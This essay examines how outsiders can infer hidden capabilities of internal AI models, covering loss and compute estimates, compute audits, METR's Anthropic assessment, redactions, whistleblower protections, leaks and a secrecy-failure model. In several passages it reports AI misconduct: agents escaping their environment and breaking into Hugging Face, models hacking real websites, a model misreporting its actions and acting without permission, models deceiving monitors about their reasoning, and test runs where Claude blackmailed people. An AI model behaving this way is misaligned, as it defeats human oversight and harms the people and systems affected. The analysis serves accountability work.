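A shorter delay can therefore hide as much progress. On OpenAI's curve, six weeks at the new rate lowers the loss by about 0.018, compared with about 0.013 for seven months at the old rate. If Anthropic was improving at a similar pace, the public was further behind Mythos Preview just before its announcement than it had been behind GPT-4, at least in pretraining.

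According to overfeed.news, OpenAI said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, has almost exactly that loss. If it has the same pretraining as the September model that solved Navier–Stokes, the public got access to a model with that pretraining about two and a half months after OpenAI set the September model to work on the problem. But two models with the same loss can differ a great deal.

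### What loss misses

Loss doesn't reflect the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than either but scored only 137. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

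Outsiders therefore know how well OpenAI's unreleased November model predicts code, but not how capable it is. GPT-4o and o3 are 22 points apart, about three times the gap between Fable 5.2 and Anthropic's best internal model. AECI covers both stages of training, but Model 2 shows that it can miss a particular skill.

Kaplan argued that a company could also make its loss look worse with almost no harm to its business, because customers don't buy models for their loss. To get a worse capability score, it would have to weaken its product or lie. Pachocki and Kaplan had little reason to understate their companies' progress in these voluntary disclosures, but that could change if crossing a certain loss threshold meant stopping work.

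### Guessing ability from computing power

Before these disclosures, outsiders often inferred a model's ability from estimates of the computing power used to train it. Kaplan undermined this method on 4 December, when he wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. He added that outside estimates had typically been too high. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic clarified that the totals included reinforcement learning.

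Vladimir Nesov, an outsider who replied to that post, had guessed too high. He had estimated about 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 models and now thought that at least some of them had used less than 10^26. He pointed out that a claim about "most" models leaves room for exceptions, and that Mythos and Fable may well have used more.

This kind of mistake makes hidden models look weaker than they are. Treat a model's ability as depending on its effective computing power,

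E = C × a,

where C is the number of operations and a is the efficiency of the training methods. Outsiders can test a released model, so they have a fair idea of E. If they guess that C is three times its true value, they will conclude that a is a third of its true value. Suppose they later learn that the company has trained a secret model with 10^26 operations. They will expect it to be about as good as a model that took a third as many, and it will surprise them.

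Training efficiency also changes between models. Nesov guesses that new methods in 2026 made each operation about three times as productive, so a model that once took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would now take 10^26. If a company used those methods to train a much better model with the same number of operations, someone who tracked only computing power would see no progress.

Anthropic had a competitive reason to hide these totals. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese report, says that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that publishing the information would hurt the company somewhat competitively, but thought the issue had become too important to keep it secret. His statement also made Anthropic look good, since he said the company believed it trained models more efficiently than other companies.

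McCandlish also warned that a legal threshold of 10^26 operations, like the one in SB 53 and the RAISE Act, could miss capable models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25, even though it expects the change to affect its own models more than most competitors'.

### Money, chips and staff

Total spending is an even rougher guide. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. DeepSeek's figures for V3 allow a rough estimate of one model's share. At about 330 trillion operations per second for each chip, 10^26 operations would take about 84 million chip-hours. At DeepSeek's price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $170 million, or less than 2% of Anthropic's bill for the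 quarter.

Anthropic's chips and costs are different, but even if the true cost were several times higher, a company this large could train another frontier model without any visible change in its spending, because most of its computing power goes on other things, such as serving customers, running experiments and generating training data. Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so a large budget shows that a company can afford to make rapid progress, but not whether it has done so.

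Data centres have the same drawback, since outsiders can estimate how many chips they hold but not what the chips are doing. Revenue mostly shows how good a company's released models are. Hiring is ambiguous too, because a company might stop recruiting researchers because it had automated their work or because it was spending more on sales.

### Discoveries and accidents

A scientific discovery sets a minimum for what a model can do. Outsiders learned from OpenAI's proof that it had something stronger than GPT-6 Astra, which they couldn't have learned from any estimate of its spending. But OpenAI had set thousands of agents to work on the problem, so a reader couldn't tell from the proof alone whether a brilliant model had solved it or a somewhat weaker one had made an enormous number of attempts. Companies also choose which discoveries to publish, so outsiders can infer little from the lack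 of a published discovery.

Accidents can reveal AI capabilities that a company hasn't chosen to disclose. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development as a result. The break-in gave outsiders evidence of what the agents could do without anyone publishing a test score. Computing power would have been a poor warning sign, since McCandlish said, according to IT之家, that reliance on the 10^26 compute threshold had left the incident outside the rules.

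Accidents can also go unnoticed. In his review of the August risk report, Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only when the trouble at OpenAI led it to review its old records. If a developer can miss its own model breaking into a website, the website's owner may never learn that an AI did it.

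### Making computing power auditable

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies account for all the computing power they use. The records are meant to let outsiders check whether a company has slowed its work on more capable AI, but they would also limit what it could hide.

Each company would keep a database of every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the type of work, who or what started it, the kind of chip, the hours used and, where relevant, the model and data involved. It would also record whether customers' conversations were used for training. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to separate work that makes AI more capable from other work.

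It might then publish the totals every two weeks, with an error estimate and descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. An outside auditor would check the results. Dean and Larsen want companies to report in documents where false statements are punished, first in the safety framework that SB 53 requires and later in something stricter, such as financial reports.

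In Dean and Larsen's example, a company that isn't slowing down uses 66% of its computing power for capabilities, and one that is slowing down uses 20%. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies were under strong pressure to misreport. That is small enough to tell the two apart. But if the 6% is a share of all a company's computing power, it would be about $600 million a quarter at Anthropic's rate of spending, more than three times the rough cost of 10^26 operations. In that case, the audit could confirm that a company had slowed down without ruling out that it had trained one more frontier model.

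The audit would also measure effort rather than ability, and Kaplan's figures show how much the two can differ. Outsiders would learn more from testing the internal models directly. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to embedded evaluators, who are independent testers with access similar to an employee's. Such a tester could have examined Mythos Preview in February, although the public would have learned only what the tester was free to publish.

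## What do developers' published reports leave out?

Few people will ever test models from inside an AI company, so everyone else depends on what developers publish. A developer can leave a subject out of a report, or cover it but withhold the evidence. Outsiders can count the missing subjects fairly easily, but when evidence is missing they have to rely on what someone tells them.

### Counting the subjects that companies cover

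*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on how much they disclosed, mainly about their flagship models. Each company could score up to 100 points by giving enough information on subjects such as the size of its training data and the energy used in training. Seven companies sent the researchers reports on their own practices. For the other six, including Anthropic, the researchers gathered the information themselves.

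The average score was about 41. IBM got 95, the highest in the index's history, and without IBM the average would have been about 36. xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use.

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. The researchers changed many of the indicators and added companies in 2025, so that year's lower average isn't directly comparable with 2024's. Most companies with earlier scores lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 14 for OpenAI and 37 for Mistral, though the new indicators may explain part of that too. AI21 Labs is a clearer case of a company disclosing less, because in 2024 it published how much computing power and energy it used for training, and in 2025 it didn't.

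Some of these omissions are not strategic. Researchers first asked companies to submit reports for the 2024 index, and the companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. If they disclosed it because they were asked, they probably hadn't been withholding it deliberately.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of the Frontier Model Forum, came in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a high one. Each company could end up there on its own, so the similarity looks like parallel conduct. The five also don't all leave out the same things, since Anthropic disclosed almost everything OpenAI did and more. That is mild evidence against an agreement, although a pact to hide one or two capabilities would barely affect a score out of 100.

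A company can score highly and still understate its models' capabilities, because the index measures whether the company covers a subject, not whether its statements are true. A company whose model can work unaided for a day gets the same credit if it reports only two hours. It could also keep a much stronger model in-house and lose few or no points. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually published tests of capabilities and risks, but often with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them.

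### Numbers that Anthropic volunteered

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development. In June 2026 the company therefore published figures from its own records, including the eightfold rise in code per engineer. The Decoder noted that Anthropic was sharing such data for the first time and that the real productivity gain was unclear.

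Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies. Under standard economic assumptions, AI coding tools alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers in every model Kwa considered. This result holds only if a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions. Let research output grow with the amount of code raised to the power w, where w is the weight of coding in research. If w is one third and nothing else changes, eight times the code gives

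8^(1/3) = 2

times the research. If w is one half, the result is 2.8. But if AI uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the useful code has only quadrupled. With w at one third, research output then rises by a factor of about 1.6.

Anthropic's claim that Mythos Preview made its staff four times as productive is also open to interpretation. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a straightforward reading, in which AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee did four hours' work in each hour, including time spent thinking and in meetings. The author thinks this is very unlikely.

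In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

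Anthropic chose what to measure for these figures and how to define it, and most readers could not examine the underlying records. Still, a company that wanted to hide AI's contribution to its research would probably not have published them, and some readers suspect that they exaggerate that contribution.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR got much closer to those records for the assessment it published on 5 November 2026. Anthropic invited METR to review internal data and interview staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models free of charge.

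METR's evidence included about 15 interviews, employee surveys, records of staffing and computing power, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. Anthropic also shared measurements from both main stages of training and forecasts of a future model's results. But Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR didn't have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models.

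METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate varies with the data and the method.

| Basis of the estimate | Multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores under other methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
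| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, making its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Lorica adds that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

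METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On that estimate, if Anthropic's pace doubled, it would have risen by only 20% without AI's help. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

Adding Anthropic's newest internal model raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and had otherwise kept its old pace. The internal models' scores make that hard to believe. While Anthropic kept those scores private, outsiders were likely to underestimate both how fast its models were improving and how good its best one was.

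### What Anthropic removed

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could tell readers that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR shared its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

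Mowshowitz says the missing material includes METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know that METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration, but not which obstacles it considered or how it ruled them out. Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the full evidence makes a stronger case than the public version, but readers can't check that either. The public evidence rests largely on AECI, which supports anything from a slight acceleration to nearly a tripling, depending on the method.

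Anthropic's reason is plausible. A competitor that knew how much computing power Anthropic gave to each part of its training, and what it got in return, could copy the parts that worked best. The redactions also didn't hide the acceleration itself, since Cotra had only the public version when she concluded that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. But the conclusion that Anthropic let METR publish, weeks before the company sold shares to the public, was one that investors might like. We can't tell from this case whether Anthropic would have been as open about a finding that made it look weak.

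A British parliamentary committee asked for the full report on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White broadly agreed with METR's conclusions and said the redacted material was commercially sensitive. White conceded, however, that withholding the evidence "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work", and called this a trade-off the company was still assessing.

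Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He accepted that Anthropic might have good reason not to publish the material, but argued that the company could still show it to a committee in private. He also thought Anthropic's reasoning strengthened the concern that AI developers put competition ahead of public safety.

Byrne's argument is good, since members of Parliament don't train AI models. Anthropic may doubt that politicians can keep a secret, or may not want to set a precedent for other parliaments. It had already shown the evidence to METR, so it doesn't object to every outside reader. But METR had agreed that Anthropic could decide which details became public, and a parliament might not accept that condition.

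A report without redactions can still be incomplete. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report contained no specific redactions that the company wanted METR to comment on. Yet Anthropic had relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey, and readers saw only summaries of the results. METR did not review whether leaving out the rest was appropriate. Readers of the November assessment at least knew that Anthropic had removed important evidence, and its reason for doing so.

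### Leaving without a trace

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview on 24 February, so METR may have seen the model weeks before the public heard of it.

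METR first wrote a private report for each company, which then decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote a single public report within those limits. The companies received a draft a week before publication but had no right to block it, which METR considers a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

Other terms favoured the companies. A company could withdraw for any reason, without public notice, before approving the use of its information. Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public details about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it judged the missing details highly relevant to its conclusions, and some interesting supporting details were left out without a note.

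Letting companies leave without public notice removes much of the pressure to disclose. If METR had named the participants at the start and one had then dropped out, readers would have wondered why. As it is, they can't tell whether a company missing from the report left halfway through, refused to take part or was never invited. A company with bad news can therefore hide among those with nothing to report, as in Dye's model of disclosure.

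METR also had reason to hold back, because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to provide "robust accountability".

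An outside evaluator can have an incentive to leave things out even when it takes no money. The companies didn't need to agree with one another to benefit, because each could negotiate with METR separately. Stricter terms might have produced a fuller report, but fewer companies might have taken part. METR favours clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

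### What developers could disclose about internal models

Charnock and colleagues propose a list of what developers should disclose about the models they use internally. The list also covers public models if the developer uses them for sensitive internal work, such as AI research or generating training data. The table gives examples from the list and the harm each kind of disclosure could do.

| Subject | What the developer would disclose | Possible harm |
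|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Scores on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, and large differences from its public models | Rivals could learn about its strategy or hear of a new training run early |
| Usage | Which tasks the models do, how long they work without human steering, and what share of changes to its training systems an expert reviews | Rivals could copy its working methods, and officials might object to how independent the models are |
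| Safeguards | How it monitors the models and how it has tested its defences | Attackers or a misaligned model could learn how to evade them |
| Governance | Which uses it forbids, and roughly how many employees have access | It might examine its own practices less closely |

Charnock and colleagues think their split between public summaries and private details would avoid most of this harm. A developer could also publish some facts after a short delay, such as whether an internal model belongs to the same family as a public one. But private disclosure doesn't solve the problem for a developer whose practices would alarm the regulator. Charnock and colleagues concede this, but reply that developers benefit from finding such problems before they cause a serious incident.

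Testing internal models regularly also takes effort. As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. The 90-day limit alone would have done little for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 42 days after giving it to staff. The requirement to report major updates would have mattered more, but a developer could weaken it by deciding which updates are major.

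Another weakness of the recommended benchmarks, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, is that the best models may be close to the maximum score on both, as Charnock and colleagues note. If one model solves 96% of the tasks and a much more capable one solves 98%, a developer can report both scores accurately and still give outsiders little idea of the difference in capability. Anthropic's CoBench leaves more room for improvement, but outsiders can't run it because it is made from the company's own research problems.

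### Safety research that stays unpublished

Some critics accuse developers of holding back safety research too. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that DeepMind had become especially cautious about papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rivals.

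Most unpublished safety work probably has an innocent explanation. Writing a paper takes time that researchers could spend on their next experiment, and many results are too minor to publish. Publishing a reliable way around a model's safeguards could be dangerous. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training, began as a safety technique and then helped make chatbots commercially successful. A company could withhold a similar discovery for competitive reasons, safety reasons or both.

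Avoiding bad publicity is a less innocent motive for leaving results out. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which Claude blackmailed people, or contacted the authorities when it thought a user was breaking the law. Some of the press coverage was hostile to Claude, even though Anthropic had described some of this behaviour as concerning. A competitor that ran similar tests and published nothing would have avoided such coverage, whether or not it knew what Anthropic was doing.

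Customers only partly counteract this motive. They will pay for a model that doesn't delete their files, so a developer has reason to advertise that kind of safety, though it may keep the method secret. Similarly, Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that self-driving car companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage. Customers have much less reason to pay extra for a lower risk of a worldwide catastrophe, because each would bear only a tiny share of the harm.

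Withholding safety research can also conceal capabilities. A test in which a model blackmails someone reveals both a dangerous tendency and an ability to find compromising information and work out how to use it. A developer that keeps the test private to protect its reputation also hides that ability, even if it would willingly advertise the same skill in a model that summarises company email.

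## What have whistleblowers and leaks revealed?

Employees know much of what a developer leaves out of its published reports, and any of them could tell a journalist or an official. But they have to consider their jobs, their shares and the confidentiality agreements they have signed. In 2024 a dispute at OpenAI showed how severely a company could penalise people for speaking out.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

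OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kelsey Piper revealed the terms in Vox in May 2024. *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces a passage in which she wrote that the ban lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* quotes a clause in which employees promised to keep the agreement's terms confidential "now and forever". Kokotajlo had left that spring without signing, although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth.

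Altman wrote on 18 May, according to TechRepublic, that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. The company then promised not to cancel vested shares under any circumstances, and released former employees from one-sided bans on criticism. It is unclear whether it told all of them, and anyone it missed would still have been bound not to say so. Ordinary confidentiality agreements also stayed in place, so former employees who had been released could criticise OpenAI but still couldn't publish an internal model's test scores.

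On 4 June, Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton and 11 other current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Eleven of the 13 had worked at OpenAI, and the four who were still there signed anonymously. They wrote that AI companies had "substantial non-public information about the capabilities and limitations of their systems", and only weak obligations to share some of it with governments. The letter did not name any hidden capability. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up anonymous reporting channels, and not to punish employees who went public after those channels had failed. They also accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, which would cover much of what outsiders might want to know about an internal model.

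A complaint to the SEC became public the following month. ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* describes a letter of 1 July in which anonymous whistleblowers asked the agency to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage people from raising concerns with regulators. Whistleblower Network News adds that OpenAI's bans on criticism made no exception for talking to the SEC. The complaint concerned the contracts, not what any model could do. Senator Chuck Grassley then asked OpenAI about its safety practices and whether it had removed the restrictions, and requested the new wording by 15 August if it had (Grassley, 2024).

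### Who the law protects

The signatories of the open letter pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal activity. Suppose an employee knows that her company's unreleased model can do a month of a researcher's work overnight. The company hasn't told anyone outside, but it has broken no law and made no false statement. The table shows which protections she could rely on if she spoke out.

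| | Who is protected | For reporting what | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state's Attorney General, federal authorities, or certain people in the company |
| EU whistleblower directive | Workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | A breach of EU law, which since August 2026 includes the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in limited cases |
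| US securities law | Anyone who reports to the SEC | A possible breach of securities law | The SEC |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill | Employees and contractors working on AI | A breach of federal law, a security lapse, or failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger | Federal officials, Congress, or a supervisor |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. An employee who knew that a model could give expert help with a biological weapon might qualify for whistleblower protection. The employee in the earlier example probably wouldn't, unless she had reason to think the research was leading to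 a loss of control. If her job was to train models rather than manage their risks, she might not be eligible at all.

EU law wouldn't help her either without a breach. She might have a case if the company had left the ability out of a document it had to give the EU's AI Office, but an employee in San Francisco would have trouble using European protections. The SEC would be interested only if the company had misled investors. It pays whistleblowers a share of large penalties, but it can't penalise a company for keeping a lawful secret, so she would get no award.

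Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but Congress had not passed it by the end of that year. To be protected under the bill, an employee would have to show a danger, a security lapse or an offence. Federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets to an official in confidence, but only to report a suspected breach of the law.

None of these laws clearly protects an employee who reveals an impressive but lawful AI capability, and giving the test results to a newspaper would be even riskier. An employee worried about a danger has more legal protection than one who thinks the public ought to know how far AI has advanced. We should therefore expect leaks to reveal more about dangers and misconduct than about capabilities.

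### What came out in 2025 and 2026

The best-known disclosures of these two years mostly fit that expectation.

| Disclosure | Date | What people learned about | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's embargo on some papers | April 2025 | Withheld research | Former researchers told the Financial Times |
| OpenAI's unpublished paper on levels of AI ability | June 2025 | A way of measuring capabilities | Sources told Wired |
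| Mythos Preview | March 2026 | A capability | Press coverage about a week before the announcement |
| The break-in at Hugging Face | Summer 2026 | A safety failure that also revealed a capability | Accident |
| Alpöge and Buckmaster's mathematical result | September 2026 | A capability, in exaggerated form | A rumour that reached OpenAI |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | September 2026 | A safety failure and, in outline, a capability | The Wall Street Journal, with an OpenAI interview |
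| Employees' fears about internal models | November 2026 | Safety failures and, in outline, capabilities | More than two dozen sources told Axios |

No formal complaint produced any of these disclosures. Reports to California's Attorney General or the SEC normally stay confidential, though, so people may have complained without the public knowing, and officials could already know of a capability that the public doesn't.

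The Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra was only partly a leak. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, by name. She said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more prone to pressing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

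Zeff also reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI had planned to release it in October, so the public heard about these abilities roughly when it would have anyway. But OpenAI could have cancelled the release without announcing it, and outsiders would have had little reason to notice.

Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November, cited more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said both companies had unreleased models "far more powerful" than their public ones, and that these were difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a false account of it. Many employees no longer thought the models could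 be released safely, and some wanted the companies to stop training new ones.

The sources gave Axios no test scores, and Mills noted that the power of unreleased models had already been shown publicly. An Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and another such model had helped OpenAI solve hundreds of mathematical problems. Ten days later, readers could check the phrase "far more powerful" against Kaplan's AECI scores, which put Anthropic's best internal model roughly three and a half months ahead of its best public one. That is a large lead if progress is fast, but less was hidden than the phrase might suggest. The sources may also have meant skills that the index doesn't measure well.

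Neither company denied the report. OpenAI told Axios that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. According to Mills, people at both companies were discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies kept them internal, customers could no longer find out what the best models can do, and the public would depend more on employees for that information.

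None of the disclosures in the table revealed a major capability that outsiders had no idea existed. A leak from November 2023 comes closer. Reuters reported that OpenAI researchers had written to its board about a powerful discovery, which some employees connected with a project called Q*. With enough computing power, the new model could solve some mathematical problems at the level of a schoolchild, which researchers thought was promising. Reuters hadn't seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board never received one. About ten months later, OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons through problems before answering and that press reports linked to Q*. The leak therefore revealed a real line of research early, but so vaguely that people spent months arguing about what it was.

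### Estimating how fast secrets fail

People often assume that a big secret can't last because somebody would talk. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to put numbers on this idea. He wanted to show that conspiracies on the scale of a faked moon landing would soon collapse. Let N be the number of people who know a secret, p the chance that any one of them exposes it in a year, and t the number of years. The chance that it has come out by then is

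L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

The expression (1 − p)^N is the chance that nobody talks in a year. Subtracting it from 1 gives the yearly rate of exposure, and the rest of the formula adds up the risk over t years. Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out, assuming each had at least a 50% chance of exposure by the time it ended.

| Secret | People counted | Years until exposure | Estimated p |
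|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, an internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.1 in a million |
| The Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 4.2 in a million |
| The FBI's use of unsound forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Suppose that 1,000 people at an AI developer know about a hidden capability. At the FBI's rate, the chance that nobody talks in a year is 0.999755^1000, or about 78%. The yearly rate of exposure is therefore 0.22, and

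L = 1 − exp(−0.22) ≈ 20%.

The chance of exposure rises to 48% over three years. At the lowest rate, it is 0.4% after one year and 1.2% after three. By the paper's estimates, a group the size of an AI laboratory could keep a secret for years, although news reports presented the paper as proof that large conspiracies fail.

The estimates are weak, though. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes could use only secrets that came out, because nobody can count the others. The three cases also have little in common. Researchers had openly published results from the Tuskegee study in medical journals, whereas Edward Snowden had to plan carefully and take great personal risks to expose PRISM. Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that none of the three whistleblowers had been part of the conspiracy, although Grimes's model is about conspirators giving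 themselves away.

Grimes also counted whole workforces instead of only the people who knew the secret. He did this deliberately to make p as low as possible, and he acknowledged that far fewer than 30,000 people probably knew about PRISM. If only 300 people knew, p would be about 409 in a million, a hundred times his estimate. Counting whole workforces makes p too low, but leaving unexposed secrets out of the sample makes it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

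There were mistakes in the mathematics too. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017), Robbins pointed out that Grimes's formula makes the chance that a secret has already come out fall as the people who know it die. That is impossible, because something the public knows can't become secret again. Robbins thought the mistake barely affected the main results, because the groups in question were so large that their secrets would come out before many members died. In PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016), Richard Tol wrote that statisticians had known since 1972 how to handle risks that change over time.

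Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, adds up the risk as the number of people changes, which avoids the problem. But both versions oddly cap the chance of exposure within one unit of time at 63%, however many people know. That unit is a year in the 2016 paper and a week in the 2021 paper. The simpler calculation in which everyone has an independent chance of talking, (1 − p)^(N × t), has no such cap.

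### How much does silence prove?

Nobody has leaked news of a capability that could transform the economy overnight. How far this should reassure us depends on how often such a secret would stay quiet if it existed. Suppose we start by thinking there is a 20% chance that some company is hiding a major capability. Let q be the probability that such a secret would stay quiet for a year. If there is nothing to leak, we will certainly hear nothing, so after a year of silence the probability of a hidden capability is

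0.2q / (0.2q + 0.8).

If we start with a 20% probability that an organisation is hiding a capability, and a hidden capability has a 30% chance of going a year without a leak, then a year without one lowers the probability to about 7% (0.06 / 0.86). If that chance is 80%, the probability falls only to about 17% (0.16 / 0.96). A year without a leak is fairly good evidence against a hidden capability in the first case, but very weak evidence in the second.

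Grimes's highest rate gives a q of about 80% for 1,000 people. For q to be 30%, each person would need about a 0.12% chance of talking in a year, roughly five times that rate. The Axios report suggests that AI employees may be even less discreet. If 5,000 people at the two companies knew about the debates and 25 spoke to the press within a year, each had a 0.5% chance of doing so. If 1,000 such people knew a secret, q would be under 1%, and a year's silence would almost rule out a hidden capability. But those sources described their fears in general terms to a reporter who was asking about them. They might not have handed over evidence of a specific ability, because doing so would make them easier to identify and sue.

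A company can raise q by telling fewer people. If it divides its work into compartments, an engineer may improve one part of a model without seeing what the whole model can do. Compartments also slow research, because people can't learn from one another's results. A company will need fewer people as AI does more of the research, which is an important part of the argument that it could keep an intelligence explosion secret. The table is based on the assumption that each person has a 0.12% chance of talking in a year.

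| | Chance that a secret stays quiet for a year | Chance of a hidden capability after a year's silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people know | 30% | 7% |
| 200 people know | 79% | 16% |
| 50 people know | 94% | 19% |
| 1,000 people know, but the public believes only one leak in three | 67% | 14% |

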